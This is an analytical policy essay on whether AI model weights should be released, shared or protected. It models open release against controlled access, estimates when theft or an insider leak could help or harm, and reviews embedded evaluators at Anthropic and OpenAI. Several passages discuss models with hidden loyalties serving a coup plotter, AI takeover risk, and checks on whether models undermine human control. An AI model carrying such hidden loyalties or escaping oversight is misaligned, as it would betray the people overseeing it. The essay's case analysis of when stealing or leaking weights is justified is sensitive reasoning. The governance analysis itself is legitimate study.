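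If the developer withholds a model, adversaries obtain an adequate substitute at the rate λS per year and defenders at the rate λD. The average wait is one year divided by the rate, so at Commey's baseline rates of 0.95 and 0.70, adversaries wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43. Withholding favours adversaries, giving them the capability for longer than defenders, exactly when λS exceeds λD. Commey discounts later years at 0.35 a year, which makes the adversaries' baseline advantage worth about 0.18 years, or roughly two months.

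Open release gives everyone the model at once, but it adds nothing for groups that would have had a substitute anyway. The chance that a group would still lack a substitute after *t* years is *e*^(−λ*t*), so this is also the share of the capability that release adds for that group.

| Group | Chance of having a substitute after one year without release | Share of the capability that release adds |
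|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunists | Close to zero | Nearly all |

Defenders therefore gain more than sophisticated adversaries, provided the model is equally useful to both. Commey's baseline makes the model slightly more useful for attack, which brings the figures closer, to 0.43 and 0.47. The order reverses if defenders have the better alternatives. With λS at 0.2 and λD at 1.5, for example, release adds 0.82 for adversaries and 0.22 for defenders. Opportunists gain most in all these examples, and whether to publish depends heavily on their number and the harm each can do.

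Faster adversaries strengthen the case for release, because withholding the AI model deprives them of less. In a simplified version of the formal model, where harm rises in proportion to capability, there is at most one threshold for λS, below which the developer should keep the AI model closed and above which it should release it.

The threshold depends on θ, the net cost of publishing if adversaries had no other way to get the capability, divided by the harm they could do with permanent access. With Commey's discount rate, publishing is better when adversaries find a substitute at a rate above 0.35 × θ/(1 − θ) per year. If θ is 0.6, this means finding one in less than about 1.9 years on average. If θ is 0.9, it means less than four months. If θ is 1 or more, because opportunists would do great harm or because nobody can recall the weights, keeping the model closed is better however quickly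 adversaries find a substitute.

Commey then compared four policies in a fuller model, in which a large gap between attackers and defenders does disproportionate harm. Welfare in this model has no natural unit, so only differences in welfare are meaningful. Commey also tested 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs in a separate scan.

| Policy | Welfare at the baseline | Share of combinations in which it is best |
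|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then public release with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

In the baseline case, the best head start for selected defenders is 1.72 years, but Commey does not recommend that length because head starts in the model were capped at two years. Controlled access was best in 2.5 per cent of combinations when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2 per cent when it was in the highest. The speed of adversaries mattered less. Controlled access was best in 25.3 per cent of combinations with the slowest adversaries and 12.9 per cent with the fastest.

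These shares are not probabilities, because Commey chose the ranges for illustration. Widening the ranges raised the share for controlled access from 18.3 to 32.3 per cent, and narrowing them lowered it to 7.7 per cent. Nobody has measured λS or λD. The published lag of open-weight models is a poor substitute, because a hospital may need much longer than a spy agency to put a downloaded model to use.

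After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the company's response team tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the team finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines. Withholding the strongest models can therefore hinder defenders, but a legal alternative was good enough in this case.

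### From withholding to theft

Commey counts theft as one of several ways to get a substitute and does not compare its effects with those of a public leak. The calculations below extend Commey's model and do not appear in the paper. They keep the baseline inputs and change only who gets the weights and on what terms.

A private theft raises λS but not λD. Because rates from separate routes add, λS would rise from 0.95 to 1.95 if weak security let adversaries steal a model about once a year on average. They would then have an 86 per cent chance of holding a substitute after a year, while the defenders' chance would stay at 50 per cent. The adversaries' discounted advantage would grow from 0.18 to 0.52 years. If they stole the model on the day the developer finished it, the advantage would be 0.95 years.

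That last case lowers welfare under controlled access from −1.459 to −1.951, almost exactly the figure for publishing the model with minimal restrictions. Only the adversaries get the model, so opportunistic misuse increases little, but defenders wait well over a year on average for a model that matches it. They can't count on the thief to share it. Banerjee notes that publishing a stolen American model would also damage a state's diplomatic relations, because it would reveal the theft.

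A public leak gives everyone an unguarded copy at once, so it resembles publication with minimal restrictions more than publication with safeguards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that thieves, unlike legitimate developers, have no reputation or business to protect by keeping a model safe. Defenders would also benefit less from a leak than from a lawful release, since many would avoid stolen weights. If this halved both the added benefits and the added number of defenders, welfare would fall to about −2.67, compared with −1.96 if the stolen weights were as useful as lawful ones.

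Both the theft and the leak therefore leave the world worse off than if the model had stayed under controlled access. But a successful theft also weakens the case for keeping the model closed, because withholding it still delays defenders but no longer denies the adversary anything. At the baseline, the theft increases the advantage of publishing with safeguards over controlled access from 0.35 to 0.84. Commey reaches the same general conclusion for any adversary that already has an adequate substitute, unless avoiding opportunistic misuse and irreversible harm is worth more than what defenders lose.

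All these results leave out the main argument for leaks. Commey sets the one-time loss from controlled access, which includes political capture, at zero in the baseline and raises it as high as 0.90 in the scans. The leak at −2.67 would have to reduce this loss by more than 1.2 to break even. If it removed 20 per cent of the loss, as in the first example of the break-even rule, the whole loss would have to exceed 6.1. That is about 3.6 times the total discounted harm the model predicts from attacks and misuse under controlled access without theft. Someone who fears a permanent dictatorship might accept a number that large, but it is far outside the range Commey tested.

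The model also treats every sophisticated thief as an attacker, so it cannot represent a state that uses its stolen copy only to resist domination by the AI's owner. The break-even rule suits such a theft better, because *p* can stand for the chance that the leading country would dominate the others permanently.

### Four cases

The table applies the break-even rule to illustrative numbers. One point is a one-percentage-point chance of a loss as large as *C*, so a one-percentage-point chance of an epidemic a tenth as bad as a lasting seizure of power counts as 0.1 points.

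| Case | Benefit (*p* × *r*) | Added danger | Verdict | Assumption that would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public leak of an ordinary model | 5% × 0.5% = 0.025 points | 0.01 points | Slight help | The model gives amateurs much more help with biological weapons than free models do |
| A rival state's theft of a model that automates AI research | 5% × 40% = 2 points | 4 points | Harmful | The leading country has more than a 10% chance of seizing permanent dominance |
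| An insider's public leak under a captured government | 50% × 5% = 2.5 points | 0.6 points | Helpful | The ruler already has loyal military AI, or the copy comes too late |
| Public leak of a model with decisive attack abilities | 10% × 10% = 1 point | 5 points | Harmful | Defenders have already used the model to remove most of the weaknesses it can exploit |

An ordinary model here is one only slightly better than the models anyone can download. Leaking it hardly changes who holds political power or the chance of a catastrophe. Everyday effects that the rule leaves out, such as lower prices and slightly more fraud, may matter more.

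Greenblatt's post suggests that the verdict could hold even if the model helped amateurs make biological weapons. He thinks publishing such a model would probably do more good than harm, even though he estimates it would cause 100,000 deaths a year. He expects publication to reduce the larger danger of an AI takeover, because outside researchers could study the model in ways a commercial service does not allow and the public would become more aware of what AI can do. But he calls the benefit uncertain and would not campaign for publication.

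One commenter on the post objected that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models of the time and mostly worked with much smaller ones. Greenblatt replied that he saw a substantial chance that further open models would basically not matter. The objection applies even more strongly to leaks, because universities would hesitate to work on stolen weights. A leak would therefore cause most of the deaths that an open release would, but allow only part of the research. Greenblatt also assumes that the model would pose little danger behind good safeguards, which makes a leak look worse by comparison.

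His own conclusion about publication changes once models can speed up progress in AI methods by about 1.5 times. That situation is close to the second case, the theft of a model that automates AI research. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a rival who steals weights could erase years of technological advantage and make a race worse. Stealing a model that automates research could save the thief years of work.

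In the table, such a theft removes 40 per cent of *p*, the chance that the leading country seizes permanent dominance, because the thief stays close behind for a while. The theft also adds four percentage points of risk. Three come from racing, which raises the chance of AI takeover from 10 to 13 per cent, and one comes from the chance that the thief's rulers use the model to entrench themselves at home. If *p* is above 10 per cent, the benefit exceeds these four points, and the theft lowers the total risk instead of raising it.

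Whether *p* is that high depends partly on politics inside the leading country. Davidson doubts that the United States would completely dominate the rest of the world without a coup at home, because many powerful groups there favour democracy, trade and good relations with allies. A dictator would not face that restraint. If the leading country is close to a coup, a rival's theft of the weights is much easier to justify, though the rival may be no better governed.

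The thief's compute affects both how much a theft restrains the leader and how likely it is to start a race. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a future in which models improve mainly by doing more computation for each answer, while the weights stay at roughly the level of GPT-4. A thief would save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which was falling about fourfold a year, and would still have to pay for all the computation used to produce answers. Such a theft would do little to restrain the leader or to start a race.

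The insider's leak under a captured government looks best because *p* is so high. A ruler who already controls the courts and the AI companies may have an even chance of holding power indefinitely, and the leak needs to remove only a small part of that chance to outweigh the 0.6 points of danger. Of those points, 0.5 are for epidemics, using Greenblatt's higher estimate and the comparison with 10 million deaths, and 0.1 is for racing.

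The benefit disappears if *r* falls below about 1.2 per cent, which could easily happen if the army's machines already obey the ruler. An insider who waits until the ruler's intentions are beyond doubt may act too late for a copy to help. But someone who acts at the first sign of danger could easily be wrong about *p*. If the government is not captured and *p* is 5 per cent, the same leak brings a benefit of 0.25 points, which is less than the harm it does.

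The last case concerns a model that can defeat computer or public-health protections that most people depend on. Such a model also makes its owner more dangerous. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* argues that Claude Mythos makes some coups more plausible, because a plotter would need fewer accomplices to cause targeted disruption. In the table, *p* therefore doubles to 10 per cent. A leak would give copies to the plotter's opponents but also to every criminal group, which is assumed to add five percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe as bad as *C*.

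The verdict would reverse only if the added danger fell below one point. In hacking, this might happen if software makers had used the model for months and users had installed the resulting fixes. It is less plausible for a new disease, because vaccines take longer. The leak would do less harm if a hostile state already had the model, because that state would gain nothing new and the defenders it was attacking might benefit. But criminals and terrorists who had no other way to get the model would still gain nearly all of its abilities.

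## Getting the check without the theft

A public leak that gives a model to a ruler's opponents also gives it to criminals. An owner who shares a model voluntarily can choose the recipients, so a supreme court could have the same AI as the president without a ransomware gang getting it too. Whether such sharing can replace leaks as a check on power depends on what each sharing arrangement requires and who can end it.

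### Sharing by choice

A law, or a clause in the government's purchase contract, could give courts, legislatures and auditors the same model that the executive uses. These institutions would also need money for computing, staff who know how to use the model, and an account that the executive can't close. Access through the developer's servers keeps the safeguards in place, but a single order can cut it off, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June 2026. A copy in the legislature's own data centre would be harder to cut off but would give thieves another target. If five institutions each had an independent 3 per cent chance a year of having their copy stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 14 per cent.

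A government can also buy its AI from several companies, so that no single company's staff can plant a hidden loyalty in all of it. This helps only if the systems check one another. Suppose an army has four suppliers, each with a 5 per cent chance of selling models that secretly serve a plotter. The chance that all four do so is less than one in 100,000, but the chance that at least one does is about 19 per cent. Four suppliers are much safer than one if the honest systems can detect and stop a disloyal system, but more dangerous if the honest systems do nothing and a tenth of the army is enough for a coup, as Davidson suggests.

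Anthropic's Project Glasswing already gives defenders early access to a strong hacking model. Such a scheme needs a fair way to choose the defenders and a model owner willing to delay wider sales. It can help protect an army or a power grid from a plotter's hacking, but a newspaper or an opposition party would not obviously qualify for a list of organisations that maintain important software.

Finally, an owner could promise to publish each model's weights after a fixed delay, but the right delay is hard to set. Open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, so publishing after a year would add little to what people could already download. Publishing after two months would add more, but it would give many hospitals too little time to repair their systems. The promise would matter most if other companies stopped publishing, because the public would then have no other way to keep up.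 Publication is as permanent as a leak, but the owner can remove dangerous knowledge first, and businesses can lawfully use the model.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company and examine models that the public can't see. They could replace one benefit of a leak, outside testing of the weights for hidden loyalties or dangerous abilities, but they don't give anyone a model to use.

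In September 2026, Amodei promised to give such evaluators "employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started. The six evaluators have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic can't veto their reports, as Boero noted in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

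Anthropic soon used its right to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what it had left out. It could also disagree with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers therefore get findings that are unwelcome to Anthropic, but can't check most of the evidence behind them.

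A committee of the British House of Commons asked to see that evidence. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that commercial sensitivity might justify keeping the material from the public, but that it did not rule out showing the material to the committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

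OpenAI's evaluators have narrower access, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-like access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported criticism that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

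The terms differ between assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine human control. The terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) let OpenAI ask Apollo to redact the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because the conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

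Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment and may report which requests OpenAI refused. But it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and those are the models that would give a plotter inside the company an advantage. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee has some power, since its members have twice formally requested delays to models, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). The group still doubts that the foundation supervises the company independently enough.

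In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects to the comparison with banks, arguing that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. A bank can't dismiss a government examiner, but if Anthropic ended its arrangement with METR, METR could warn the public but not insist on staying. Funding is also unsettled, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announced that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years.

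### When the holder refuses

The table compares these arrangements with a secret theft.

| Arrangement | Who receives the capability | Do safeguards survive? | Is it reversible? | Does it work if the holder refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret theft | The thief | No | No | Yes, if the thief can get past the security |
| Access for several branches of government | Courts, legislatures and auditors | Yes, on the developer's servers | Yes | Only if a law still binds the holder |
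| Several suppliers | The government that buys | Mostly | Yes | Partly, since the buyer can turn to another supplier |
| Early access for defenders | Selected organisations | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Delayed open-weight release | Anyone with the hardware | No | No, once the weights are out | No, unless a law can compel publication |
| Embedded evaluators | Nobody, though the public learns more | Yes | Yes | No, unless the law gives them a right to stay |

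Most of these arrangements are better than theft in every column except the last. They are safer because a company can withdraw access from a criminal, but it can also withdraw access from a court, which makes them weaker against a determined ruler.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the extreme case in which the first project to build AGI improves it so quickly that the project becomes stronger than every government. The project could then publish its models or give the weights to political leaders, but "that would be the project's choice". A private company is less likely to reach this position than a government, because its own government can watch it and take it over by force, while nobody in the country has that kind of power over a government project. Foreign countries might still get the weights by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips, but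 only while the project is weak enough to fear such threats.

Consent can weaken long before then. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model for testing by a leading British AI safety institute. Altman's promise of employee-like access became much narrower within about two months. Neither company was planning a coup. Someone planning one would have far more to hide, and would probably stop sharing access just when other people most needed it. This is the best argument for a check that doesn't depend on permission.

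Developers could partly solve the problem by consenting in advance. A developer could deposit an encrypted copy of each new model abroad and divide the key among five institutions, such as courts and allied parliaments, so that any three could unlock it. The developer could not then take the copy back. If a plotter had a 10 per cent chance of capturing each institution, independently of the others, the chance of capturing the three needed to misuse or block the copy would be about 0.9 per cent. The real chance would be higher, because a ruler who can intimidate one court can often intimidate another. The developer would also have to keep making deposits, since a year-old copy would be a poor match for the ruler's current model.

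But nobody can ensure that theft happens only to developers who abuse their power. Suppose five of every 100 developers would use their models to seize power. Weak security exposes the weights of all 100, so the public also bears the danger of thefts or leaks from the other 95, which would prevent no coup. The thief also chooses when to steal, and may sell the copy to the ruler's security service rather than help the opposition. A leader who refuses to share a model will probably guard its weights closely, which makes theft less dependable against the worst holders than the table suggests. A court can at least direct its order at the abuser, provided that someone is still willing to enforce it.

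### One Western project or several

A government can buy from several suppliers only if several exist. Some people would prefer to merge the West's leading AI efforts into one project, partly because a single project might be easier to protect. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson considered the idea in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024).

A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and could draw on the government's best protection. It would also be a more valuable target, and rivals might attack it before its defences were ready. If it became very large, it might have more staff and buildings to guard than the separate companies combined. Hadshar and Davidson think its weights would be harder to steal but that China would try harder, so the effect on China's chances is unclear. A merger is more likely to shut out weaker attackers, but the gain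 is modest because companies that reached SL3 could exclude most criminal groups without merging.

The project would more clearly concentrate power. With no Western competitor, it would have little reason to sell its best models, and fewer outside experts could detect a secret loyalty. It would also work more closely with the US government, so the country would have fewer independent centres of power. The project's designers could let other companies sell access to its models, or limit its right to lobby and buy media companies. But the project or the government could drop these policies, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling to survive.

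The merger would end most racing between Western companies, but regulation could also reduce racing, and competition sometimes pushes companies to make their products safer. Pooling the companies' chips might lengthen the American lead over China and leave more time for precautions, but China might respond by merging its own projects and speeding up. Hadshar and Davidson find it very unclear whether one project would be better than several, but their best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

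One critic doubted that the government could protect several projects as well as one, because a thief can attack whichever is weakest and each project adds people who might leak secrets or spy. This objection is strong if the projects have equally good models, but the weights of a project that is a year behind are worth less to a thief, so only the leaders need the strictest protection.

The same critic argued that AI takeover, or the spread of weapons that could end civilisation, might matter more than concentrated power. Hadshar and Davidson doubted this but had not modelled it, and they put the risk from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, lower than many researchers do. Someone who thinks that risk is 30 per cent has more reason to want a merger, but only if merging would slow the race with China, one of the effects the pair found hardest to predict. The critic also thought that people without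 the best AI could wait a few years for it to spread. Hadshar and Davidson replied that even a short period of extreme inequality in AI could make totalitarian rule more likely.

### Choosing a security level

A government can require several companies to protect their weights without merging the companies. How strict the protection should be depends on what the model can do, and the regulator should set stricter sharing requirements in exchange as the model gets more powerful. The table gives one reasonable set of choices.

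| What the model can do | Attackers to exclude | Sharing to require in exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Little that free models can't do | Criminal groups and disgruntled employees (SL3) | Sale to any lawful customer, and publication after a short delay if tests find no new danger |
| Much better hacking or weapons work than free models | Most operations by leading state hackers as well (SL4) | Early access for defenders, under published rules that the company does not apply alone |
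| Most of the work of AI research | The strongest states (SL5), and the company's own leaders if they try to bypass the controls | Access for courts and legislatures, a second supplier for the government, and evaluators with legal rights |

The cost of protecting an ordinary model from the strongest states is hard to justify, because they could soon download something similar. SL3 also stops employees from posting the weights in protest, so the regulator should give employees a protected way to report wrongdoing to someone outside the company.

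Theft by foreign spies matters much more once a model can automate AI research, because it could take away the time the leader needs for safety work. On Anthropic's own timetable, that capability could arrive months before its stronger security. In that case, the company should wait for the stronger security before using the model for research, because starting earlier would give the strongest intelligence services a chance to steal the model when it is most valuable.

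A government can also bargain with companies over protection, because they probably can't reach SL5 without help from its security agencies. But these agencies answer to the executive, and some of the sharing is meant to limit the executive's power, so the legislature should set the terms by statute. It could make the help conditional on access for courts and opposition parties, and on evaluators whom neither the company nor a minister can dismiss. It could also give the evaluators the right to show an unredacted report to a legislative committee in confidence, which is what the British committee is now trying to obtain by letter.

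These commitments should take effect before the higher security level does, because a company that still needs the state's help has more reason to accept them. If the company refuses, the government can withhold contracts or, where the law allows, permission to train the next model.
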